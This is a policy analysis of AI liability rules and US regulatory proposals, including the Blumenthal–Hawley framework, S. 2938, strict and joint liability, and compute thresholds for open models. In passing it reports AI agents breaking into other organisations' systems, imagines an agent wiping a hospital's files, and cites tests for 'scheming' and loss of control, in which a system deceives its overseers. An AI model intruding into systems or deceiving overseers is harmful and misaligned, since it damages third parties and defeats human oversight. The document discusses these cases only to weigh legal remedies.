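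Joint and several liability matters most when the main culprit has no money. Suppose a criminal uses a model to cause $200 million in damage, and a court puts 70% of the blame on the criminal, 20% on the deployer and 10% on the developer. The criminal has nothing and the deployer has only $10 million. If each is liable only for its own share, the developer pays $20 million and the victims recover $30 million. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays $190 million and the victims recover the full $200 million.

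The developer in this example pays 95% of the damages although it bears only 10% of the blame. CAIP accepted this because otherwise the victims, who were not to blame at all, would bear the loss. The rule only divides damages after a court has found the developer liable, so under negligence the victims must still prove that the developer was careless.

### Whether a $100 million loss shows carelessness

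CAIP defended its strict liability rule by arguing that if an AI system causes more than $100 million in damage, "it is fair to assume that the developer was careless". Whether that assumption is fair depends on how common carelessness is and how much being careful reduces the chance of such damage.

Suppose a careless developer's model has a 2% chance of causing a loss this large, and a careful developer's has a 0.5% chance. If 100 out of 1,000 models come from careless developers, those 100 would cause an average of 2 large losses, and the other 900 would cause 4.5. Careful developers would then be responsible for about 69% of the large losses, and CAIP's assumption would be wrong more often than right. If half of the models came from careless developers, they would cause an average of 10 out of 12.5 large losses, or 80%, and the assumption would usually be right.

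The total loss may also depend on how many people use the model. If a model gives bad laundry advice that ruins a $20 shirt for each of five million people, it has caused $100 million in property damage. CAIP did not explain whether small losses would add up in this way.

American courts already allow a limited version of the inference. A jury may infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Traditionally, the defendant also had to control the thing that caused the accident. A developer could argue that it did not control a model running on someone else's instructions.

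CAIP's better argument for strict liability was that standards of care go out of date too quickly for courts to rely on them. This argument does not assume that the developer was careless, but it applies just as well to a loss of $1 million, so it does not explain the threshold. In practice, the threshold would spare developers from strict liability for everyday mistakes. It would also require victims who lost $99 million to prove carelessness, but not those who lost $101 million.

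### When the threat of damages makes a developer careful

A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in harm. For $10 million, it could add a safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.5%. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the loss:

Without the safeguard: 0.02 × $1 billion = $20 million

With the safeguard: 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million

The safeguard costs $10 million and prevents $15 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying from society's point of view. The table shows what a developer interested only in money would do, assuming courts have all the facts and consider omitting the safeguard careless.

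| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the safeguard | Developer's expected cost with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $10 million | Omits it |
| Negligence | $20 million | $10 million | Buys it |
| Strict liability | $20 million | $15 million | Buys it |
| Negligence, assets of $100 million | $2 million | $10 million | Omits it |
| Strict liability, assets of $100 million | $2 million | $10.5 million | Omits it |

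Both kinds of liability lead a rich developer to the same decision, but they differ in who bears the remaining $5 million of expected harm. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing, so the victims bear it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm, so it has a reason to look for further safeguards and to consider whether releasing the model is worthwhile.

Victims must also prove negligence. If they prove carelessness in only 40% of cases, omitting the safeguard costs the developer 0.4 × $20 million, or $8 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. A developer that expects victims to succeed less than half the time will save money by being careless. In a July 2026 summary of a model bill on strict liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) called proof of negligence "an impossible burden" when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

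Strict liability does not help if the developer cannot pay. A developer with $100 million can lose only $100 million, so a 2% chance of disaster has an expected cost to it of $2 million. The safeguard would reduce this to $500,000, so the developer would spend $10 million to save $1.5 million. In this example, a developer needs assets of about $667 million before strict liability makes the safeguard worth buying. Under negligence it needs only $500 million, because buying the safeguard removes all of its expected liability instead of three-quarters of it. A large company can also limit how much it could lose by moving risky work into a subsidiary with few assets.

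The largest AI companies could pay $1 billion in damages, but a big enough disaster would bankrupt any of them. A company can't lose more than it owns, so its loss stops growing once the harm exceeds that amount. Liability is therefore weakest as a deterrent to the largest disasters, which the safety groups feared most.

### Insurance and punitive damages

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the developer with $100 million had to insure against the full $1 billion, an insurer that priced the policy at exactly the expected cost would charge $20 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. The developer would spend $10 million on the safeguard to save $15 million on the premium. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place and estimate the risk, and insurers have almost no record of large AI losses. Insurers also could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster.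 American law has required nuclear plants to carry insurance since 1957, but it caps the total that the industry has to pay.

Weil proposed a way to deal with harm too large for anyone to pay for in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in smaller cases where the company could still pay. The extra amount would reflect the risk of catastrophe the company had taken.

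For example, suppose a company releases a model with a 2% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million. If the company is worth $10 billion, it stands to lose only 0.0001 × $10 billion, or $1 million, which leaves $99 million of expected harm that it can ignore. To make up the difference, a court would add the following to the damages for the $50 million accident:

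$99 million ÷ 0.02 = $4.95 billion

The company could pay this, and the prospect of paying it would make the company take the larger risk seriously before releasing the model.

Existing law would not allow an award like that. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the paper, names the limits on punitive damages and the need to prove negligence as the two main gaps in the law. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour. The award in the example is also 99 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional.

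The method also requires a court to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. In the example, if the true probability were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the right award would be about $50 million. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by far more than this factor of 100, so two juries could hear the same evidence and reach very different figures.

Readers of Weil's summary raised another problem: companies might prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely, for instance by filtering out a model's embarrassing answers and leaving its underlying behaviour unchanged. Weil agreed in the discussion that this was a danger. The proposed solution was to make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the accident was linked to the catastrophic risk. Damages would be high if the only way to prevent the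 accident was to make the model fundamentally safer and low if a simple filter would have prevented it, so companies would gain little from relying on filters.

That still requires a smaller accident to happen first. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, no court will have had a chance to award punitive damages. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation was in place. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), arguing that liability directly addresses the central problem with frontier AI, which is that companies take too much risk because other people bear most of it. In Weil's view, making companies pay for harm corrects this without requiring a regulator to know which precautions are best.

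Weil's argument is convincing for harms that companies can pay for, and for those that give some warning. For a sudden catastrophe, it depends almost entirely on insurance. By February 2026 Weil was combining strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks, according to Harvard Law School's talk announcement, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026). An insurer or regulator would have to measure these dangerous capabilities, so the scheme would need some of the same tests as a licence.

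### Section 230 and the June 2023 bill

Some AI companies might have avoided liability altogether by relying on Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user libels someone on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network.

The protection does not cover material that the service helped to create. A chatbot composes new sentences, so its developer appears to be at least partly responsible for them, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in February 2023. A developer could still argue that the content came from the user's request and from the people who wrote the training data, and the courts had not settled the question.

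On 14 June 2023, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. Under the bill, Section 230 would not have blocked a lawsuit or prosecution over conduct that involved an online service using or providing generative AI. The bill defined generative AI as a system that can produce new text, images, audio, video or other media in response to prompts or other data.

The bill would have removed a defence without creating a new right to sue. Someone libelled by a chatbot would still have had to prove the libel. The wording could also have applied to ordinary websites. If a user wrote a libel with a social network's built-in writing tool and posted it there, the network might have lost its protection for that post.

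The bill, which Congress did not pass, would have made little difference to liability for the disasters that worried the safety groups. A hospital whose files were wiped by an AI agent would be suing over the damage, so its claim would not need to treat the developer as a publisher.

### Open-weight developers and innovation

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off customers and charge enough to cover the damages it expects to pay. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Under strict liability, it could owe damages years later for the actions of strangers who never paid it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it in the cloud and harms another company. The model's developer, the cloud provider and the business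 could all be defendants.

Supporters of liability can reply that this is a reason for more care before release, since the developer alone decides whether to publish weights that it cannot recall. This is a good reply for a company like Meta, which can afford both the tests and the damages. It is weaker for a university laboratory, because a university with a large endowment would probably stop releasing models. A group of volunteers could ignore the rule because they would have no assets to lose.

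Lawmakers can make exceptions to developer liability. A second model bill that the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless somebody else "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. This exception would rarely protect open-weight developers, because people are known to retrain open models to remove their safeguards, which makes such changes foreseeable. The European Union's new product-liability law exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which protects volunteers but leaves companies liable.

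Critics also argue that liability discourages useful products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that two of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. One was the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would let people sue AI developers under product-liability rules. The bill's sponsors replied, in a summary published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, that it would not stop companies from innovating and would only reward safe design.

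The sponsors' reply is too simple. Suppose a model produces $500 million in benefits, of which the developer keeps $60 million as profit, and causes $80 million in expected harm even with every sensible safeguard. Releasing it would bring society a net gain of $420 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $20 million. Under negligence the developer would not be liable, so it would release the model and the victims would bear the $80 million.

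The developer could instead charge more. Its users gain $440 million, so they could cover the missing $20 million, and the price would then reflect the harm. The objection is therefore strongest for models that developers give away. Liability also has one advantage over licensing for innovators, because a developer whose model harms nobody pays no damages and never has to wait for permission, though it may still have to pay for insurance.

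### Liability law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed an AI liability directive in September 2022. It would still have required claimants to prove fault, but would have made their claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused what the system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

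The revised product-liability directive survived and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. Axios notes that it will make compensation easier to get for harm from defective commercial systems. A claimant has to show that the product was defective, but does not have to prove carelessness. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital in the earlier example could not use the directive.

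American courts have begun to apply product-liability law to AI without new legislation from Congress. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed his mother's product-liability claim to go ahead, but did not decide whether the company was liable.

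Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and injured people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling an unreasonably dangerous product. They would have four years to sue. The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law, which the law firm thought might be unfair to defendants.

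The bill combines negligence and strict liability. Some claims depend on a lack of reasonable care, but Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a developer that had taken "all possible care" could still be liable for an unreasonably dangerous system. Unlike the 2023 proposals, the bill is not aimed mainly at the most advanced systems, and it has no special rule for very large losses. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the present Congress passes it.

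The Trump administration's legislative framework of March 2026 opposed open-ended liability and opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misused their tools, The Fulcrum reported. That would have defeated the main purpose of CAIP's joint and several liability. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn the same month would instead have allowed claims against developers for negligence and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. It would also have phased out Section 230, PYMNTS reported.

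By autumn, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He and David Sacks argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules. But Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. In the same article, Weil warned that the law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

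At the end of September, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill to close this gap. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness is usually harder to prove than negligence, so the hospital might still lose. At a hearing the next day, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers instead.

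On 7 October 2026, Representative Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act for comment before introducing a bill. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The hospital is one such third party, since it never bought or used the agent.

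FLI has since narrowed its request. Its July 2026 model bill would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, which is closer to CAIP's 2023 position than to FLI's that year. FLI's product-liability bill covers other harm and would cancel contracts in which frontier developers pass their liability on to smaller companies.

Democrats are preparing bills on company liability for when they take control of Congress in January, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

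## What the Blumenthal–Hawley framework took up and what it left out

The framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced on 8 September 2023 shared several ideas with the safety groups' proposals, including licensing. Blumenthal chaired the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. Their framework was an outline of about 500 words, without the definitions, deadlines or penalties that a bill needs.

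### Registering and licensing

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) would require companies to "register with an independent oversight body" if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. The full text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and proposals.

The senators did not define "sophisticated" or set a compute threshold. GPT-4 clearly qualified, but it was unclear whether Llama 2 or Falcon 180B did. The facial recognition clause covered much smaller models. A ten-person company selling face-matching software to shops would have had to register, even if its model needed a tiny fraction of GPT-4's compute.

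After that first sentence, the text switches from registering to licensing. The "licensing requirements" would include registering information about models and would depend on the developer maintaining programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (rules for handling the data a model uses) and reporting adverse incidents. The senators apparently used "register" and "licensing" for the same duty. They never wrote that a company without a licence must not train or release a model.

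Readers filled this gap in different ways. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that only licensed companies would be allowed to work on models like GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) also assumed that developers would have to apply for and receive a licence. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy kept closer to the framework's wording and discussed which companies would need to register.

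WIRED and CAIP probably had the better reading. The text refers to "companies seeking licenses", and conditions on a licence mean little unless somebody can refuse applicants who don't meet them. Three days after the announcement, Blumenthal also spoke of companies applying for licences, according to News 12 Connecticut's *Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley work on bill to protect public* (2023). Even on this reading, the senators had not decided whether a developer needed the licence before training, before release, or only within some period after applying.

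The conditions also required companies to have certain programmes, without requiring particular results. A company that tested a model properly and found that it gave useful help with making a biological weapon would still meet the testing condition as written, because it had a testing programme. The senators may well have expected the oversight body to refuse such a company, but they gave the body no standard for doing so.

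### Audits, lawsuits and export controls

The oversight body could audit companies that applied for licences. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wanted accredited outside auditors to do this work. The senators also wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to limit regulatory capture and the "revolving door" between regulators and industry. They did not say how long people would have to wait before moving between the body and an AI company.

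The framework proposed only that Congress consider letting state attorneys general share the power to enforce the rules. A state could then take a company to court even if a federal agency neglected its job.

The framework would have let people sue when a model breached their privacy, violated their civil rights or caused another harm that courts recognise, and it would have ruled out a defence under Section 230. But it did not propose strict liability or joint and several liability, or say what a plaintiff would have to prove. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's files, the hospital might have had a clearer right to sue but still have lost for lack of evidence that the developer was careless.

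The senators wanted outright bans on some harms, including nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and election interference.

The framework called for export controls and sanctions to limit transfers of advanced models, chips and related equipment to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries responsible for gross human rights violations. It did not include a register of chips inside the United States, so an American company could have bought 32,000 H100s without telling anyone what they were for, unless another part of the licensing rules required it.

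Developers would have to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limits, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers the data they needed to evaluate it. A public database would hold information about models and serious incidents. Companies would have to label deepfakes, for instance with watermarks, and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system.

The last heading covered consumers and children. If an AI system refused someone a loan, that person would have a right to know that AI was involved and to have a human review the decision. People would control how AI systems used their personal data, and generative AI involving children would face "strict limits".

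The table compares the framework with the safety groups' designs.

| Subject | Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Safety groups' proposals in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | GPT-4 as an example; high-risk uses | CAIS and CAIP: numerical limits, such as compute or test scores |
| Permission | Licence conditional on four programmes; timing unclear | CAIP: before development or deployment. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute: before deployment, with proof of safety |
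| Audits | By the oversight body | FLI: by accredited outside auditors |
| Emergency pause | None | CAIP: in a national security emergency |
| Chips | Export controls | CAIP: export controls and a domestic register |
| Reports on models | Public database | FLI: compulsory reporting of large training runs |
| Liability | Right to sue; no standard of fault | FLI: strict. CAIP: strict above $100 million in damage. Both: joint and several |
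| Deepfakes | Some bans; watermarks or other labels | FLI: standards for identifying AI-generated content |
| Children | Strict limits on generative AI | No separate measure |

The framework deals mostly with harms that were already happening in 2023, which the catastrophic-risk proposals treated as secondary or left out. It does not mention biological weapons, loss of control over AI or human extinction. The letter from Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute came closest to the framework in the harms it covered, since it included bias and behavioural manipulation as well as weapons of mass destruction.

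### Where the clauses came from

CAIP's endorsement and the FLI–Encode letter appeared in late October, too late to have shaped the framework. FLI's policy brief (April), CAIS's comment to the Commerce Department (June) and *Frontier AI regulation* (July) came early enough, as did Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency and Microsoft's blueprint, both from May. Resemblance to the framework does not show that any of them influenced it, especially since so many people were discussing licences.

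The senators credited their hearings for the framework. The Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review 09/01/2023—09/08/2023* (2023) presented it as following testimony from industry and academic leaders, including Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and did not name a safety group. On 12 September, Blumenthal said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others" who had testified, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

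This is good evidence that the hearings mattered, and it makes Altman a more likely source for the licensing clause than any safety group. The groups could still have been the source, because senators and their staff also read papers and hold private meetings. Some of the groups' allies had also testified, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who appeared at the July hearing and had signed FLI's pause letter.

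The origins of other clauses are easier to trace. The clause on Section 230 had the same aim as a bill the two senators had introduced in June. Blumenthal said the interest in state attorneys general arose because both senators had held that office and had a "deep and abiding affection" for its powers. Both senators also said Congress had acted too late on social media, which helps explain the framework's attention to children.

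The phrase "safety brakes" suggests that the senators borrowed from Microsoft. In May the company had called for "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, comparable to the circuit breaker in a house. The senators used the phrase in the clause on consumers, where it meant telling people about AI decisions and letting them ask for a human review. An unusual phrase is better evidence of borrowing than a common idea, but the senators seem to have taken the words without the original meaning, and they could have picked up the phrase through someone else.

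### What the witnesses said about licensing

The subcommittee heard three witnesses on 12 September: Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University.

Smith supported licences for the most advanced models and the riskiest uses, and compared them to a driving licence. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Democrat, then asked about a point the framework had left unclear, namely whether a company would need a licence to train a model, sell access to it, or use it in a product.

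Smith answered that the licence would "mostly" be to deploy a model. Ossoff asked whether Microsoft would need a licence to put a GPT model into its Office software, or whether the model would need one before its developer could offer it to Microsoft. Smith meant something closer to the second, and cited Boeing, which needs federal certification for a new aircraft before an airline can fly it. For training, Smith suggested that developers might have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended. Microsoft's version therefore combined registering training runs with licensing release. The framework's wording would have allowed this arrangement but did not require it.

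Ossoff also asked whether the law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a fixed level of capability. Smith called this a critical question that people were still working on. He said models like GPT-4 were expensive, so there would be only a few to regulate. But a university researcher might build a much cheaper model that did only four things well, and somebody might use it to create a dangerous virus. He wanted safety controls for such a model too, but did not propose a legal definition that would cover it.

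Dally wanted the government to regulate how people used AI because it would struggle to control who created the models. The parameters of even very large models would fit on a big USB drive, and a developer blocked in the United States could train abroad. He would have set stricter rules for a model that chose medical procedures than for one that controlled a building's temperature. This approach would have kept the framework's clause on high-risk uses and removed the one on GPT-4.

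Nvidia had a commercial reason to oppose limits on training, since developers bought its chips to train models. Dally was right that models are easy to move, though training the largest ones still took thousands of chips in one place. He also called uncontrollable general AI "science fiction" and proposed keeping a human between a model and anything it could seriously damage. That would help with a faulty power-grid controller but would not stop a person who wanted to cause the damage.

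Hartzog thought audits, assessments and certifications were necessary but too weak, because companies could treat them as a formality and keep the same business models. He wanted duties of loyalty and care, rules on how companies designed their systems, and bans on some practices, including emotion recognition and biometric surveillance in public places. The framework would have licensed some facial recognition companies to do work that he wanted to prohibit.

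Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, doubted that Congress was ready to write a comprehensive law and preferred "baby steps", such as telling consumers when a machine had produced something and who owned the machine. Hawley spent much of the hearing on Microsoft's business in China and on whether 13-year-olds should use its Bing chatbot. When Smith said that parents would not have to rely on trust because of the "licensing obligation", Hawley pointed out that none existed yet.

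At the hearing, Smith also recommended know-your-customer checks, which were missing from the framework. Blumenthal agreed that cloud companies should know who was using their AI computing, so that nobody could use it to get around export controls.

### What supporters wanted to add

CAIP endorsed the parts of the framework on licences, safety practices, industry monitoring, liability and controls on the spread of advanced AI. These five parts, all from the framework's first three headings, were the closest to CAIP's own programme. CAIP did not discuss the last two headings, on transparency and on consumers and children.

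The Center for AI Policy's most important request was for specific criteria to decide which systems needed a licence. It also wanted the licensing body to judge how well a developer's safeguards worked, how securely it kept its models, and whether those models could write malware, design biological weapons, copy themselves or deceive people. This would have stopped companies from meeting the framework's condition merely by having a testing programme. The Center suggested basing the security questions on a letter that Blumenthal and Hawley had sent to Meta after the LLaMA leak.

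CAIP asked for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on chips. It also asked for the new body to exchange information with similar bodies abroad. These requests were easier to meet than its proposals on licences and liability because they did not require a new theory of what made a model dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice supported a licensing system "similar to" the one Blumenthal and Hawley proposed. The two groups wrote to eight other members of Congress, including Jay Obernolte, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which provides for registering companies instead of licensing them. They also warned that "Industry voices should not dominate the conversation". Blumenthal and Hawley had just presented their framework, which followed testimony from several industry representatives.

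CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, pointed out that a government has to define safety, responsibility and harm before it can use licensing to prevent harm. It suggested starting from its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of cases in which AI has caused harm. Such records would help in writing rules for facial recognition, which had already led to wrongful arrests, but would be much less useful for writing a rule against a catastrophe that had never happened.

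### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Blumenthal had hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but the framework did not become a bill that year. On 29 September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938. It replaced the licence with compulsory government testing, in four steps:

1. The bill covers anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies an AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for commercial use. Taking steps to start such a training run is enough.
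2. The developer must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. On request, it must hand over materials the programme needs, which may include the system's code, training data, weights and details of its design.
3. A developer that does not comply may not deploy the system, which means giving anyone outside the company access to it. This includes an open-source release.
4. Each day of violation costs at least $1 million. The bill sets no maximum, so a year's violation would cost $365 million or more.

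This threshold would leave out GPT-4, the only model the senators named in 2023. The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The department would have 90 days to set up the programme. It would run classified tests in which experts attack each system as skilfully as a sophisticated criminal or foreign agent might, and give the developer a written report. Outside assessors would also test the systems where feasible.

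The tests are meant to estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. Safety groups had worried about these dangers in 2023, but the framework did not mention most of them.

Some of the definitions are hard to apply. A loss-of-control scenario includes a system behaving "contrary to its instruction", which, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200. The list of incidents also includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. Laboratory tests can show whether a model is able to break into a computer, but they can't show how it will affect wages.

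The bill bars release only if a developer fails to cooperate, whereas a licensing authority could also refuse release because of test results. If the department found that a model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, it would tell the developer in its report. But if the developer had taken part in the programme and handed over everything requested, the bill would not stop it from releasing the model the next day.

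The programme could start to work like a licence, because the bill does not define taking part and sets no deadline for finishing a test. The department could argue that a developer was not taking part until it had let the tests finish, and release would then have to wait. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argued that the reporting duty and its penalty already amounted to a "de facto regulatory scheme" and would certainly grow into an active one. It also noted that the bill provided no new funding, which would make slow tests more likely.

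The ban on deployment also has no separate starting date, so it could apply for up to 90 days before there was a programme to join. Companies already offering a model above the threshold would have to rely on the department starting the programme quickly or on a lenient reading of the law.

Licensing appears in the bill only as something for Congress to consider later. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to use the test results to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards, certification and licensing requirements, and then update the plan every year. The programme would also develop options, including nationalisation, for managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

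This order, with tests first and licences later, is close to what Anderljung and colleagues advised in 2023. Congress would know more when it decided, but a dangerous model could come out while the department was still collecting evidence, and the bill would give the department no power to stop it.

The bill also left out most of the 2023 framework, including an independent oversight body, a public database, a private right to sue, a role for state attorneys general and rules for children. Hawley pursued liability separately through the AI LEAD Act, introduced the same day.

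### The request for a vote in September 2026

A year later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on S. 2938. AI agents had recently broken into public websites, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned about the existential risks of their companies' products. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quoted the senators' conclusion: "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

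AI bills in Congress faced several obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would not act on AI before its six-week recess, which ran past the election. President Trump had just dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. By 28 September, the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

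The White House chose voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September it announced that AI executives had signed a safety document, which Trump called "morally binding", setting out controls and audits that companies should adopt. S. 2938 would have put government testers in charge and fined companies that refused to take part.

Blumenthal urged support for the bill again the next day, at a hearing on AI agents that Hawley chaired. Roll Call reported that Senator Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, also doubted that voluntary promises were enough, while most of Hawley's Republican colleagues stressed competition with China. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing group Apollo Research, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and while companies used models internally. S. 2938 partly meets this recommendation, because the duty to take part begins with training, but its ban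 does not cover a model a company keeps for its own use.

Hawley had invited Altman to the hearing, but Altman declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that it was working with members of both parties on safety legislation. Altman had testified before the same two senators in May 2023.

The latest action listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* is the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, spent part of September negotiating the rival proposal that would let the government block unsafe models. Like the AI LEAD Act, S. 2938 will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

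## What the rules would have meant for openly released models

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework had no clause on open-weight models, although the two senators had already complained about Meta's LLaMA. In June 2023 they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta seemed to have "put a powerful tool in the hands of bad actors" by releasing it. The Abundance Institute's *Regulating Machine Learning Open-Source Software* quotes this passage.

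People who used open models worried that the safety groups wanted to ban those models. Defenders of the groups usually answered that the rules were meant for a handful of future models. In January 2024 the blogger 1a3orn called that answer false and published a list of organisations. According to 1a3orn, their proposals would have made it a crime to release models already in public use, or would have held open models at roughly their existing level.

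The dispute is mostly about what would have happened if the rules had been in force earlier. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, for example, exempted models that existed when the law took effect, so nobody would have had to delete Llama 2. 1a3orn complained that Meta could not lawfully have released the model if such rules had been in force in July 2023.

A law would prevent the open release of a model only if its threshold were low enough to cover the model and it imposed a duty that the developer of an open model could not meet. A developer that only has to file a form and run some tests can still publish the weights afterwards.

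### Which released models the thresholds covered

1a3orn was right about the Center for AI Safety's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B were both well above it. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was also above it, at 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, while the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, was just below it, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

The Center for AI Safety said in its June 2023 newsletter that licensing would probably not affect start-ups and open-source developers, because current proposals covered only a few systems such as GPT-4 and PaLM. The same issue linked to news of Falcon 40B, a model built in Abu Dhabi that was the world's best open-source language model at the time. Falcon 40B had 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which amounts to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This already made it a "powerful" system under the definition the group had just sent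 to the Commerce Department.

The two statements are compatible if the group wanted licences only for the few largest models and lighter duties for the rest. 1a3orn wrote that the duties would "effectively ban" open release but did not say what those duties were, so this entry shows that the rules covered Llama 2 but does not show that they would have banned it.

The Center for AI Policy's launch proposal covered Llama 2 until the group dropped its threshold for training tokens. According to 1a3orn, the group said in a January 2024 interview that nobody would be allowed to release the weights of a model above its new, higher threshold. This would have barred the release of Falcon 180B's weights but not Llama 2's. It was the clearest ban of the proposals listed because it explicitly prohibited open release, rather than depending on how another duty was interpreted.

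1a3orn acknowledged that an American law might not have affected Falcon's developer, which was in the United Arab Emirates. But the developer trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon, so a licensing requirement for large training runs in American data centres might still have applied to it.

The Future Society's range of 10²³ to 10²⁶ FLOP probably described its top tier rather than its middle one. 1a3orn attached the range to "Type 2" models, and The Future Society used "Type-II" for its top tier, which had to meet every requirement. This reading would also explain how the group could count about ten providers in that tier in 2023, when no model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. If so, Llama 2 and Falcon 180B would both have faced the full list of duties.

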